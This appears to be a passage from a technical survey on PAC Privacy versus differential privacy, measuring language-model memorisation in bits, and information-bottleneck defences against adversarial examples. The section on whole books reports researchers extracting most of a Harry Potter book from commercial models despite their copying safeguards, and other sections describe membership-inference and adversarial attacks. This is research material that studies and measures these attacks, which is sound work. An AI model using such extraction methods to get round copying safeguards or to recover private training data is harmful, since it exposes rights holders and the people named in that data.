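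| Budget (nats) | Limit, starting from 50% | Limit, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 51% | 1.2% |
| 0.005 | 55% | 2.1% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 3.6% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 36% |

The theorem is consistent with Smith's example. It limits an attacker's chance of guessing the key to 13.7% after the all-or-nothing leak and 15.0% after the nine-bit leak. The actual chance is 12.5% after the all-or-nothing leak, which is close to the limit, but far below the limit after the nine-bit leak. A cap on mutual information therefore limits every attacker's success, even though mutual information is a poor guide to which of two releases is safer.

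### Choosing the noise by simulation

To keep within a budget $B$, Xiao and Devadas add Gaussian noise to the output, and they choose the amount by simulation. The algorithm draws many datasets from the assumed distribution, runs the procedure on each, and records how the outputs vary. It then finds the independent directions of variation and the variance $\lambda_i$ in each. Apart from a safety margin for the finite number of simulations, the noise variance in direction $i$ is

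$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}}{2B}$$

This is enough because the information that remains after adding Gaussian noise is at most $\tfrac12\sum_i\ln(1+\lambda_i/\sigma_i^2)$, which is at most $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i/\sigma_i^2$. With these variances, the second bound equals $B$. The designer has to run the procedure but doesn't have to analyse it.

If the output is a single number, the formula reduces to $\lambda/(2B)$. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients whose blood pressures have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and it publishes the average for a randomly chosen half of them. That average varies from one half to another with a standard deviation of about 0.15 mmHg. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the noise must have a standard deviation five times as large, or 0.75 mmHg, which would hardly matter to most readers of the statistic.

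In PAC Privacy, an output that barely depends on the sample needs little noise, even if it consists of many values. The typical size of the noise depends on how many directions the output actually varies in. Under differential privacy, the typical size grows with the square root of the number of values when the worst-case effect of one record stays fixed. Xiao and Devadas prove that a Gaussian mechanism can't avoid this square-root growth if its guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset.

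### What the noise comparison leaves out

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images. Each image enters the dataset with probability 1/2, and the output is the average image, which has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. According to the simulation, noise with an average overall size of 0.28 is enough to keep the information the output reveals below 1 nat. A calculation based on a variant of differential privacy gives 17.7, or 63 times as much.

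Both noise levels keep the total information within the same limit, but they don't protect individual images equally. With noise of 17.7, the output carries at most 1/60,000 of a nat about any one image, so an attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether that image was included at most 50.3% of the time. PAC Privacy's limit of 1 nat covers all the images together. That averages to at most 1/60,000 of a nat per image, but a single unusual image could account for most of the 1 nat, and 0.69 nats is enough to go from even odds to certainty about whether it was included.

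The comparison can reverse, with differential privacy needing less noise. Suppose the aim is to limit an attacker's guesses about any single image to about 60% accuracy, which corresponds to a budget of 0.02 nats. Both methods need noise in proportion to one over the square root of the budget. Differential privacy then needs noise of about 0.51, and PAC Privacy about 1.98. With the extra noise, the PAC guarantee also covers questions about the whole collection, such as whether more than half of the cat pictures were included. The corresponding limit from differential privacy would be 1,200 nats, which is too high to restrict what an attacker could infer.

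Xiao and Devadas have a tighter theorem for individuals, but it applies only to records drawn independently from one population, not to a fixed pool in which the attacker knows who the outliers are. With a budget of 1 nat and an original chance of 1%, it lowers the limit from 36% to 17% for a dataset of ten records and to 6% for one of 50.

The other main experiment trained a small neural network on half of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Noise of 3.7, spread over 24,790 parameters, kept the information below 1 nat and reduced accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.5%. This shows the method works for a procedure that differential privacy can't analyse without changing the procedure. But a bound of 1 nat is again too loose to limit an attacker's success at a 50-50 guess about one person.

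### Many questions from the same attacker

Mutual information doesn't always add up when a system answers several questions about the same data. Two answers that each carry no information about a secret can reveal it together, as skill and the decision revealed sex in the job-ad example. Xiao and Devadas showed that the limits from one of their algorithms do add up if each release uses independent randomness. Limiting leakage was harder when an attacker could choose each question based on earlier answers. For a fixed dataset, the existing solutions either let leakage grow with the square of the number of questions or needed as much noise as differential privacy.

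*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) sets the noise for each answer according to what a perfect attacker would believe after seeing the earlier answers. It proves that the total leakage is then at most the sum of the budgets for the individual answers.

The method can answer queries to a classifier without publishing the model. The owner forms 128 overlapping subsets of the data, with every record in exactly 64 of them, trains a model on each, and secretly picks one. For every query, all 128 models make a prediction. The system adds noise to the chosen model's answer according to how much the models disagree, and releases the resulting label. If each query leaks at most $2^{-32}$ nats, a million answers leak at most 0.00023 nats, and an attacker has at most a 51.08% chance of correctly guessing whether any given record was in the chosen subset. The table shows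 the effect on accuracy.

| Dataset | All data, no noise | Half the data, no noise | With noise, $2^{-32}$ nats per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 56.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| AG News articles | 91.6% | 90.4% | 79.3% |

Accuracy barely changed between budgets of $2^{-16}$ and $2^{-32}$ because of how the design adds noise. If all 128 models agree, the answer can't reveal which one the owner picked, so it needs no noise. If even one disagrees, a tiny budget requires so much noise that the answer is nearly a random choice among the labels that at least one model predicted. Accuracy therefore suffers on the cases where the models disagree, which are probably the unusual ones.

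Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack that makes the best possible inference from a given series of answers. With a budget of $2^{-20}$ per query, the theorem does not rule out complete success after a million CIFAR-10 queries, but the attack identified membership correctly only 52.5% of the time. With a budget of $2^{-12}$, it was right every time. The attacker picked queries at random from the data, so better-chosen queries might reveal more information.

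The best accuracy Zhu and colleagues cite for differentially private training on CIFAR-10 is 72.3%, at $\varepsilon=1$. At that setting, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether an image was in the training data can raise that chance to at most about 73%. PAC-private prediction reaches 87.8% accuracy and could answer about 477 million queries before its membership limit rose to 73%. Differentially private training, however, yields a model that the owner can publish and anybody can query any number of times. To get a publishable model, Zhu and colleagues used 210,000 private answers to label public images and trained a new model on them. It reached 91.9% accuracy with a membership limit of 50.5%. Differentially private training that also used public images has reached 94.7% at $\varepsilon=1$, which is more accurate, but its membership limit is about 73%.

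### Wasted budget and faster databases

Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, point out that the original algorithm usually adds more noise than necessary. Its formula gives the true mutual information only if the output follows a Gaussian distribution, and otherwise overestimates it. For example, if the output is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.80 nats, although a single bit can carry at most 0.69.

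Their alternative, Residual-PAC Privacy, measures the uncertainty that remains after the release instead of the information lost. Up to a known constant, this is the conditional entropy, which Kumar and colleagues used with the opposite sign as their leakage score. An algorithm chooses the noise by modelling a game in which the designer looks for the smallest noise that meets the target while an opponent tries to infer the data. In the Residual-PAC experiments, this method gave a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than both the original method and differential privacy. The benefit should be greatest for loose budgets, which allow weaker noise. When Gaussian noise is strong, the original formula is already nearly exact because the information depends almost entirely on the output's variance.

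*PACZero* (2026) uses a more direct method for fine-tuning language models. It reduces an update to its sign, a single bit, and calculates the exact mutual information between that bit and its noisy version. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) extends the approach to text generation, again setting the noise according to how much an ensemble of models disagrees.

Databases suit PAC Privacy because an analyst's query is easy to run on many samples. PAC-DB runs each query on 128 random halves of the data, returns the answer from one of them, and adds noise based on how much the answers vary. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan et al., 2026) replaces the 128 runs with one. It scrambles each customer's identifier into 64 bits, one for each of 64 samples, and each bit determines whether the customer is in that sample. The database can then update 64 running totals as it reads each row. Queries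 take roughly twice as long as they would without privacy. The system rejects queries that would return protected columns directly.

Battiston and colleagues state that a budget of 1/128 nats limits membership attacks to 53%, but the theorem gives about 56%. Their system can also draw new samples for every query and account for each query separately. Zhu and colleagues explain that after enough queries, almost everybody has been in some sample, so an attacker can assume that any given person took part. A limit for each query then doesn't restrict what many answers reveal together.

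### Whom the average leaves exposed

The PAC guarantee holds for data from the assumed distribution, and it averages over that distribution. Suppose a hospital publishes whether anyone in its dataset has a certain rare condition, and that under the assumed distribution the answer is "yes" for one dataset in a thousand. The answer has an entropy of 0.008 nats, so a budget of 0.02 nats lets the hospital publish it without noise. The theorem still holds, because an attacker who always guessed "no" would already be right 99.9% of the time. But if the answer is "yes", the patient with the condition has lost their privacy. Differential privacy would forbid the release, since it requires "yes" to be almost as likely without that patient as with them, however rare the condition is.

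The later systems draw a random half from a fixed pool, which solves part of the problem. Every record then has a 50% chance of inclusion, so the limit applies to each person in the pool, including the unusual ones. But the limit still averages over outputs, and it protects only the choice of which half the owner used. The definition assumes the attacker already knows the pool, so if the pool consists of a clinic's patients, someone who wants to hide that they attended the clinic gets no formal protection.

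Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that their method is unusable when nobody can simulate how the data arise, while a worst-case guarantee needs no assumption about how they arise. They object that worst-case guarantees reduce accuracy, and the 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that the loss can be large. But for counts, and for averages of numbers within known limits, the effect of one record is easy to calculate. Differential privacy can then protect each individual with modest noise, as in the average of the CIFAR-10 images, and there is little reason to accept a guarantee that holds only on average. PAC Privacy has more to offer where the worst case is unknown, as with the predictions of a neural network, provided that membership of the pool isn't itself a secret.

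## How much a language model memorises, counted in bits

PAC Privacy and differential privacy limit leakage only if the developer adds noise before release. An auditor who receives a finished language model has to find out how much of its training data the model already contains. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to count this in bits, for one text and one model at a time.

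### Code length instead of entropy

Mutual information is an average over all the datasets a developer might have collected and all the models that training might have produced. An auditor has only one dataset and one model, so mutual information can't directly measure how much that model memorised. A single fixed text has no entropy until someone specifies what else it could have been.

Morris and colleagues therefore start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. They count a text as memorised to the extent that access to the model shortens this program. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Morris and colleagues approximate it with arithmetic coding, which can compress text using any model that predicts it. If the model gives a text probability $p$, the code is about $-\log_2 p$ bits long. Averaged over many texts and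 models, the Kolmogorov version of memorisation equals the mutual information, up to a constant.

A short code alone doesn't prove memorisation, because a good model also compresses texts it has never seen. The auditor needs a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the audited model gives to text $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference model's, then

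$$\text{mem}(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

The maximum means that the code may use whichever model predicts the text better, so the result is never negative. Here is an example with invented probabilities for how each model completes a sentence:

| Completion | Reference model | Audited model | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private ten-digit phone number | 1 in 10 billion (33 bits) | 1 in 8 (3 bits) | 30 bits |
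| The value of $2^{100}$ | 1 in 2 (1 bit) | 1 in 2 (1 bit) | 0 bits |
| The last word of a proverb | 1 in 4 (2 bits) | 1 in 16 (4 bits) | 0 bits |

The audited model outputs the value of $2^{100}$ more often than the phone number, so an auditor who only counted correct completions would conclude that it had memorised the value better. Comparing the audited model's code lengths with the reference model's avoids this mistake, because the reference model can also calculate $2^{100}$.

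But the result depends heavily on the reference model. One that can't do arithmetic and guesses the 31 digits of $2^{100}$ at random needs 103 bits, so the audited model would appear to have memorised 102 bits. Underestimating memorisation matters more for privacy. If the reference model was also trained on the phone number and gives it a probability of 1 in 8, the score drops to zero, even though the audited model is just as likely to output the number. The experiments on real text carry this risk, since their reference models were trained on a larger dataset that included the audited model's training texts.

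### Bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They report that the models had 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but those in the capacity experiments had 100,000 to 20 million.

Those experiments used random training data. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units in which a language model reads text, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries exactly 11 bits, and each sequence 704. Because the data have no patterns to learn, the reference model is the uniform distribution, and any shortening of the code must come from memorisation.

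The total memorised rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. The limit was roughly proportional to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues then varied the sequence length and the vocabulary, and this figure predicted the total memorised with an average error below 2%.

Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision doesn't store training data. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter values that would store the most.

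Other researchers have confirmed that capacity grows with the number of parameters, but they get different values:

- Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random sequences of 100 binary digits. Capacity grew in proportion to size, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They counted only sequences that a model predicted with at least 90% accuracy.
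- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found about 0.785 bits per parameter.
- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and required the model to recall every one. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 facts or more.

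Basareh and colleagues also argue that Morris and colleagues tuned too few training settings and trained too briefly to reach full capacity on large datasets. In their own experiments, they tuned more settings and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. Their lower figure doesn't refute the criticism, because their test requires the model to recall every fact and gives no credit for partial knowledge.

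They also report that the width a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of parameters grows faster, because each person or place in their data had its own entry in the model's vocabulary. In the largest experiment, the table of these entries held 99% of the parameters. When they counted all parameters, the bits per parameter levelled off. The value of 3.6 bits per parameter therefore applies to one type of data, one training method and one way of counting, and may not carry over to a commercial model thousands of times larger.

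### Can an attacker recognise a training text?

Morris and colleagues prove that the amounts a model memorises about independent texts can't add up to more than the information in the model. The average per text must therefore fall once the dataset outgrows the model's capacity. They give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token.

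In the experiments on real text, memorisation rose until it reached the model's capacity and then fell as the model learned general patterns instead. With enough data, the models completed training texts no more often than texts they had never seen. Morris and colleagues had removed all duplicates from these data.

They also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. Their attack guesses "yes" whenever the model predicts the text well enough. They measure success with the F1 score, which combines how many of the "yes" guesses are right with how many training texts the attack finds. A perfect attack scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 in this setting. The law they fitted is

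$$F_1 = \tfrac12\Big(1 + 1.34\,\sigma\big(-0.034\,(r - 33.14)\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the amount of training data relative to the model's capacity. The article prints this ratio upside down, which would make attacks easier as the data grow. The constants reproduce its predictions if $r$ is the number of 64-token texts per thousand parameters. To check the law, Morris and colleagues trained larger models on datasets chosen to produce particular scores:

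| Parameters | Training texts | Predicted score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The law predicts the trend correctly, though its prediction is nine points too high in one case. Morris and colleagues say that all contemporary language models are trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. For such models, the law predicts a score of 0.5, which means this attack would do no better than guessing on the average text.

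That is reassuring only about this attack and about average texts. It can also be much easier to tell that a text was in the training data than to get the model to reproduce it. In some of the experiments, the attack scored 0.97 on models that reproduced no training texts, so a model can leak information about a text even when attempts to extract it fail.

### Rare and repeated texts

Even if a model memorises very little on average, it could still disclose many items in full. A random ten-digit phone number takes up 33 bits, so 29 billion bits could hold more than 800 million of them. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, the lowest estimate above, the same model could hold about 120 million.

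Morris and colleagues found that models memorise some texts more than others, even when the training data contains no duplicates. In a model with 20 million parameters, trained mostly on English, the texts with the rarest words were usually the most memorised. Of the 20 most memorised texts, 17 contained passages in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese text in full from its first token. If the same holds for personal data, average memorisation would understate the exposure of people with unusual names or rare circumstances.

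Repetition in the training data also affects how much a model memorises. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data into which they had inserted texts up to 256 times. Some of these texts were artificial biographies with details such as birthdays and email addresses. When a biography appeared 16 times among 100 billion tokens, attackers who knew the rest of it could infer a missing detail from the larger model almost every time. Attackers who knew only the name did much worse. The larger model saw 12.5 tokens per parameter, for which the law above predicts a score of 0.50, no better than guessing.

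The same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens, as one would expect if texts compete for limited capacity. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model no longer retained them. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough to protect someone's personal details, because models also revealed them after training on differently worded versions of the same biography. An auditor who measures the code length of only one wording could miss this memorisation.

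### Whole books

A model's average memorisation rate can hide near-complete memorisation of individual books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released for download, had memorised about 0.6% of passages in the collection on average, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It could reproduce the Harry Potter book almost perfectly from the book's first few words.

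Commercial models have safeguards against such copying, but these don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered these shares of the same Harry Potter book from four models then on the market:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
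| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Most of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure is weak evidence of how much it had memorised. Code length would avoid this problem, but an outside auditor can't calculate it without the probabilities behind a model's answers, and they could see only the answers.

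### What counts as evidence of memorisation

Morris and colleagues distrust extraction as evidence of memorisation, because users can make a model output almost anything. Some recent extraction claims are overstated. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book, but its measure counts matches as short as five words, which can easily occur by chance. Researchers usually require about 37. Cooper (2026) criticises the paper for this in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, but accepts its longer matches, some hundreds of words long, as genuine.

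Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that extraction is good evidence if researchers compare it with a suitable baseline. Morris and colleagues compare two models on the same text. Cooper and colleagues compare one model on two sets of texts, one from its training data and a similar one from after training ended. They asked OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, to continue passages from Wikipedia:

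| Length of continuation | Correct on training texts | Correct on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Ordinary predictability could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens, but hardly any at 50. This weakens the general case against using extraction to measure memorisation. It doesn't contradict Morris and colleagues' finding that training and new texts were equally easy to extract from their own models, which were trained on data without duplicates.

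For individual books, Cooper and colleagues used a recent book by the same author as the baseline. Llama 3.1 70B assigned the most predictable original 50-token passage in each newer book a probability between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, or a code of 70 to 90 bits. They counted a passage from the older book as memorised if its code was shorter than the code for the most predictable original passage in the newer one.

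By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts to appear. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, and this figure is the better guide to what users might see. The 68.5% figure matters when somebody already has the text and wants to show that the developer trained on it, since that requires only the model's probabilities.

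## Robustness through discarding information about the input

A model carries information about the input it is processing, as well as what it has memorised from training. Some researchers argue that it should carry as little information about the input as possible, to protect it from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model makes a mistake. For example, an attacker might change each pixel of a cat photo by a barely visible amount so that a classifier labels it "truck". If the classifier had discarded everything except what it needs to recognise a cat, the attacker should have less to exploit. FR-Train defends against a different attack, tampering with training labels.

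### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label, and $T$ an internal representation that the model computes from $X$ and uses to predict $Y$. Training maximises

$$I(T;Y) - \beta\, I(T;X)$$

The first term rewards information about the label, while the second penalises information about the input, with $\beta$ setting the size of the penalty. Telling ten equally common digits apart takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so $T$ can discard details such as the slant of the handwriting and the thickness of the pen.

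Neither term is practical to compute for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds that a neural network can be trained on. For the label, they use the lower bound that FR-Train's discriminators also rely on, with a decoder that predicts $Y$ from $T$. Raising this bound is the same as ordinary training to predict the label. For the penalty, they compare the representation of each input with a fixed distribution $r$:

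$$I(T;X) \le \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(T|X)\,\|\,r(T)\big)\big]$$

The representation is random. For each input, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of, say, 256 numbers, then draws the numbers from those Gaussians. If $r$ is a standard Gaussian, each number costs

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)\ \text{nats}$$

A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats to the penalty. One with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing, because it is the same noise for every image. Training therefore favors precision only where it helps the network predict the label. Alemi and colleagues expected this to help against attacks too, since a small, idiosyncratic change to an image would be unlikely to get through the noise.

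### Early results

On the MNIST digits, the bottleneck reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%, and it worked best when $T$ kept roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. Alemi and colleagues then tried the fast gradient sign attack, which brightens or darkens each pixel by a fixed amount, depending on which it calculates would increase the classifier's error. This reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to between 1% and 5%, depending on the size of the change. A slower attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, reduced ordinary networks to 0%. The bottleneck networks did better against both attacks. But some of this robustness remained when $\beta$ was practically zero, so compression can't be the whole explanation. Alemi and colleagues attribute that part to the mathematical form of their classifier.

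On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the best bottleneck network kept only about 45 bits per image and classified 80.1% of images correctly. Without the penalty, it kept over 10,000 bits and reached 78.9%. An attack that tried to make networks classify 30 photographs as "soccer ball" always succeeded against ordinary networks but only 17 times against the bottleneck network. It also had to make changes almost seven times as large as those that fooled a comparable network without a bottleneck. However, all 30 attacks made the bottleneck network give a wrong answer, so its accuracy under attack, the usual measure of robustness, was zero on these images.

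### Stronger attacks

In 2020, Fischer and Alemi reported that a refined version of the information bottleneck, the conditional entropy bottleneck, could beat adversarial training without losing accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training is the standard defence, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct answers. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, including Alemi, retested both kinds of bottleneck in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). They suspected gradient obfuscation, where successful attacks exist but following the gradients doesn't find them.

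On MNIST, some bottleneck models scored above 10% against the fast gradient sign attack when it could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so an attacker with this limit can turn every image solid grey, and no model can then do better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Scores above 10% therefore mean that the attack evidently did not find much more effective changes to the images.

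Korshunova and colleagues switched to projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and can restart from different random points. With 40 steps and changes of at most 0.2, enough restarts drove the bottleneck models' accuracy to zero. With changes of at most 0.1, the bottleneck models could be less robust than an ordinary network.

On the small colour images of CIFAR-10, the researchers trained ten models per setting and allowed changes of 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. Under a 20-step attack with one starting point, some undefended networks implausibly scored higher than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained one. The researchers then combined two much stronger collections of attacks, AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, which reduced the undefended networks' scores to zero. Scores for the conditional entropy bottleneck varied widely with the random seed, and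 the best model reached 15.8%. Even that may be too high, because unreliable gradients could still have hampered the attacks.

Korshunova and colleagues call their results inconclusive on whether a bottleneck gives any robustness. They also built a toy problem that should have suited it. One feature always predicts the label correctly and is hard to alter, while another predicts it correctly 90% of the time and is easy to alter. An ideal bottleneck would keep only one bit, taken from the reliable feature. The trained model used both features, and altering the less reliable one was enough to fool it.

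### Tests since 2025

Other defences, like bottleneck models, have also appeared more robust than they were because the tests were weak. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), many defences turned out to depend on hidden or misleading gradients, which is why AutoAttack became a standard test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without special robustness training to below 10%. Weak tests are still used, however. For example, *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) proposes a new bottleneck method and tests it with the fast gradient sign attack.

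Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, ran AutoAttack on face-recognition networks trained with two penalties that others had designed for privacy. MID penalises mutual information between the input and an internal representation, as the bottleneck does. BiDO instead penalises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), another measure of dependence. With pixel changes of 8/255, accuracy was below 0.5% with either penalty and zero without one. They therefore also tried changes smaller than a single brightness level. The table gives accuracy under these attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

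| Dataset and network | Change of 0.0025: no penalty | MID | BiDO | Change of 0.0005: no penalty | MID | BiDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 89.9% | 77.0% | 84.7% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 7.5% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 5.0% | 13.9% | 6.2% | 67.5% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 8.4% | 16.8% | 0.7% | 74.6% | 45.2% | 39.4% |

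MID helped on CelebA at the larger of the two changes to the images, but in most other cases the penalties lowered accuracy under attack. Part of that loss is unrelated to the attacks, since the penalties also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The experiment also doesn't prove that discarding information harms robustness, because on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, BiDO's standard settings didn't lower HSIC, the quantity it penalises.

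Results look much better when developers add adversarial training. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher" network that has already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a student trained with the existing version of this method classified 83.3% of ordinary images correctly and 51.8% under AutoAttack. With a new version that adds a second teacher trained on ordinary images, the student reached 84.0% and 51.9%.

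Little of this can be credited to the bottleneck. Takahashi and colleagues cite research that identifies adversarial training as the real source of robustness, which the student then acquires by imitating the teacher. Their "compression" term is the squared difference between the features of student and teacher when both are given attacked images. It rewards the student for resembling a robust network and doesn't measure how much information the student keeps. *IB-RAR* (2023) does use estimates of mutual information between layers and inputs, and reports that they improve adversarial training.

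### Why keeping less isn't enough

The final answer of a ten-class classifier already carries at most 3.3 bits of information about the image, however many bits the network used to compute it. The undefended CIFAR-10 networks that scored zero under attack also compressed each image into one of ten answers, so a network can be completely vulnerable even when the information in its output is tightly limited.

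The penalty $I(T;X)$ is an average over ordinary data, but an attacker looks for the worst input within reach. An attacker's altered images may be so unlike the data that they contribute nothing to the average. Training can then reduce the penalty without changing how the network responds to them.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on how far apart inputs are. Suppose a pixel has 256 equally common brightness levels. One representation records whether the pixel is in the brighter half of the range, and another records whether its level is odd or even. Each carries exactly one bit of information about the pixel. An attacker who can change the brightness by up to eight levels can flip the bright-or-dark bit only for the 16 levels nearest the middle, about 6% of cases, but can always flip the odd-or-even bit by changing the brightness by one level.

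The bottleneck can even favour the fragile bit. If odd-or-even matches the label in 95% of images and bright-or-dark in 90%, odd-or-even gives about 0.71 bits of information about the label and bright-or-dark about 0.53. Keeping either one retains one bit of information about the input, so a network that keeps only one should keep odd-or-even. Real images pose a less extreme version of this problem because they contain patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the label. Torp and colleagues argue that the privacy penalties make networks more likely to rely on such patterns.

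### Networks without noise

Most neural networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same representation. If the input is continuous, the mutual information between input and representation is usually infinite. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, and a layer that multiplies it by 0.001 preserves them all, even though the output hardly responds to changes in the input. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that, with several common activation functions, the bottleneck objective is infinite for almost every choice of weights.

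One reply is that computers store numbers with finite precision. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) therefore assumes a finite set of possible inputs, which keeps the mutual information finite. But the value can still be the same for a robust layer and a fragile one. If the inputs are 60,000 equally likely images, any deterministic layer that gives each image a different representation, however slight the differences, carries $\log_2 60{,}000 \approx 15.9$ bits about them.

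This problem was central to a dispute about why deep learning works. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks train in two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gain information about the label, and in a longer compression phase, they lose information about the input. They suggested that compression helps explain why deep networks do well on new data. To obtain finite values, they sorted each neuron's output into bins and calculated the mutual information from the bins.

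*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes how Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiments with different activation functions. Networks with the tanh function showed compression and those with the more common ReLU function didn't, yet both did well on new data. Binning alone can produce the difference in compression. Tanh maps 3 and 5 to 0.995 and 0.9999, which fall into the same bin if bins are 0.1 wide, while ReLU leaves them unchanged. As a tanh network's weights grow during training, more outputs crowd together near −1 and 1, so the binned estimate of information falls even though the exact amount doesn't.

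*Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that such estimates describe a geometric property, how closely the representations cluster. Clustering may still matter for learning. Some later studies have found both phases in larger networks, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites one that used a 16-layer image classifier. But that study's result depends on bin size, so it doesn't measure $I(T;X)$.

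Westphal and colleagues propose a replacement based on synergy, the information that input features provide only in combination. When they trained networks on MNIST under fast gradient sign attacks, their measure changed with the strength of the attack, but the binned $I(T;X)$ barely changed. However, the strongest attacks prevented the networks from learning properly, so the new measure may have reflected failed training. It hasn't been shown to identify which of two accurate networks is easier to fool.

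### Noise, sensitivity and the worst case

Adding noise to the representation, as Alemi and colleagues do, makes the mutual information finite and compression meaningful. But the network can still amplify a tiny difference in the input before the noise is added. For example, if a network represents an even brightness level as −3 and an odd one as +3, noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves the sign correct 99.9% of the time, so changing the brightness by one level almost always flips the sign.

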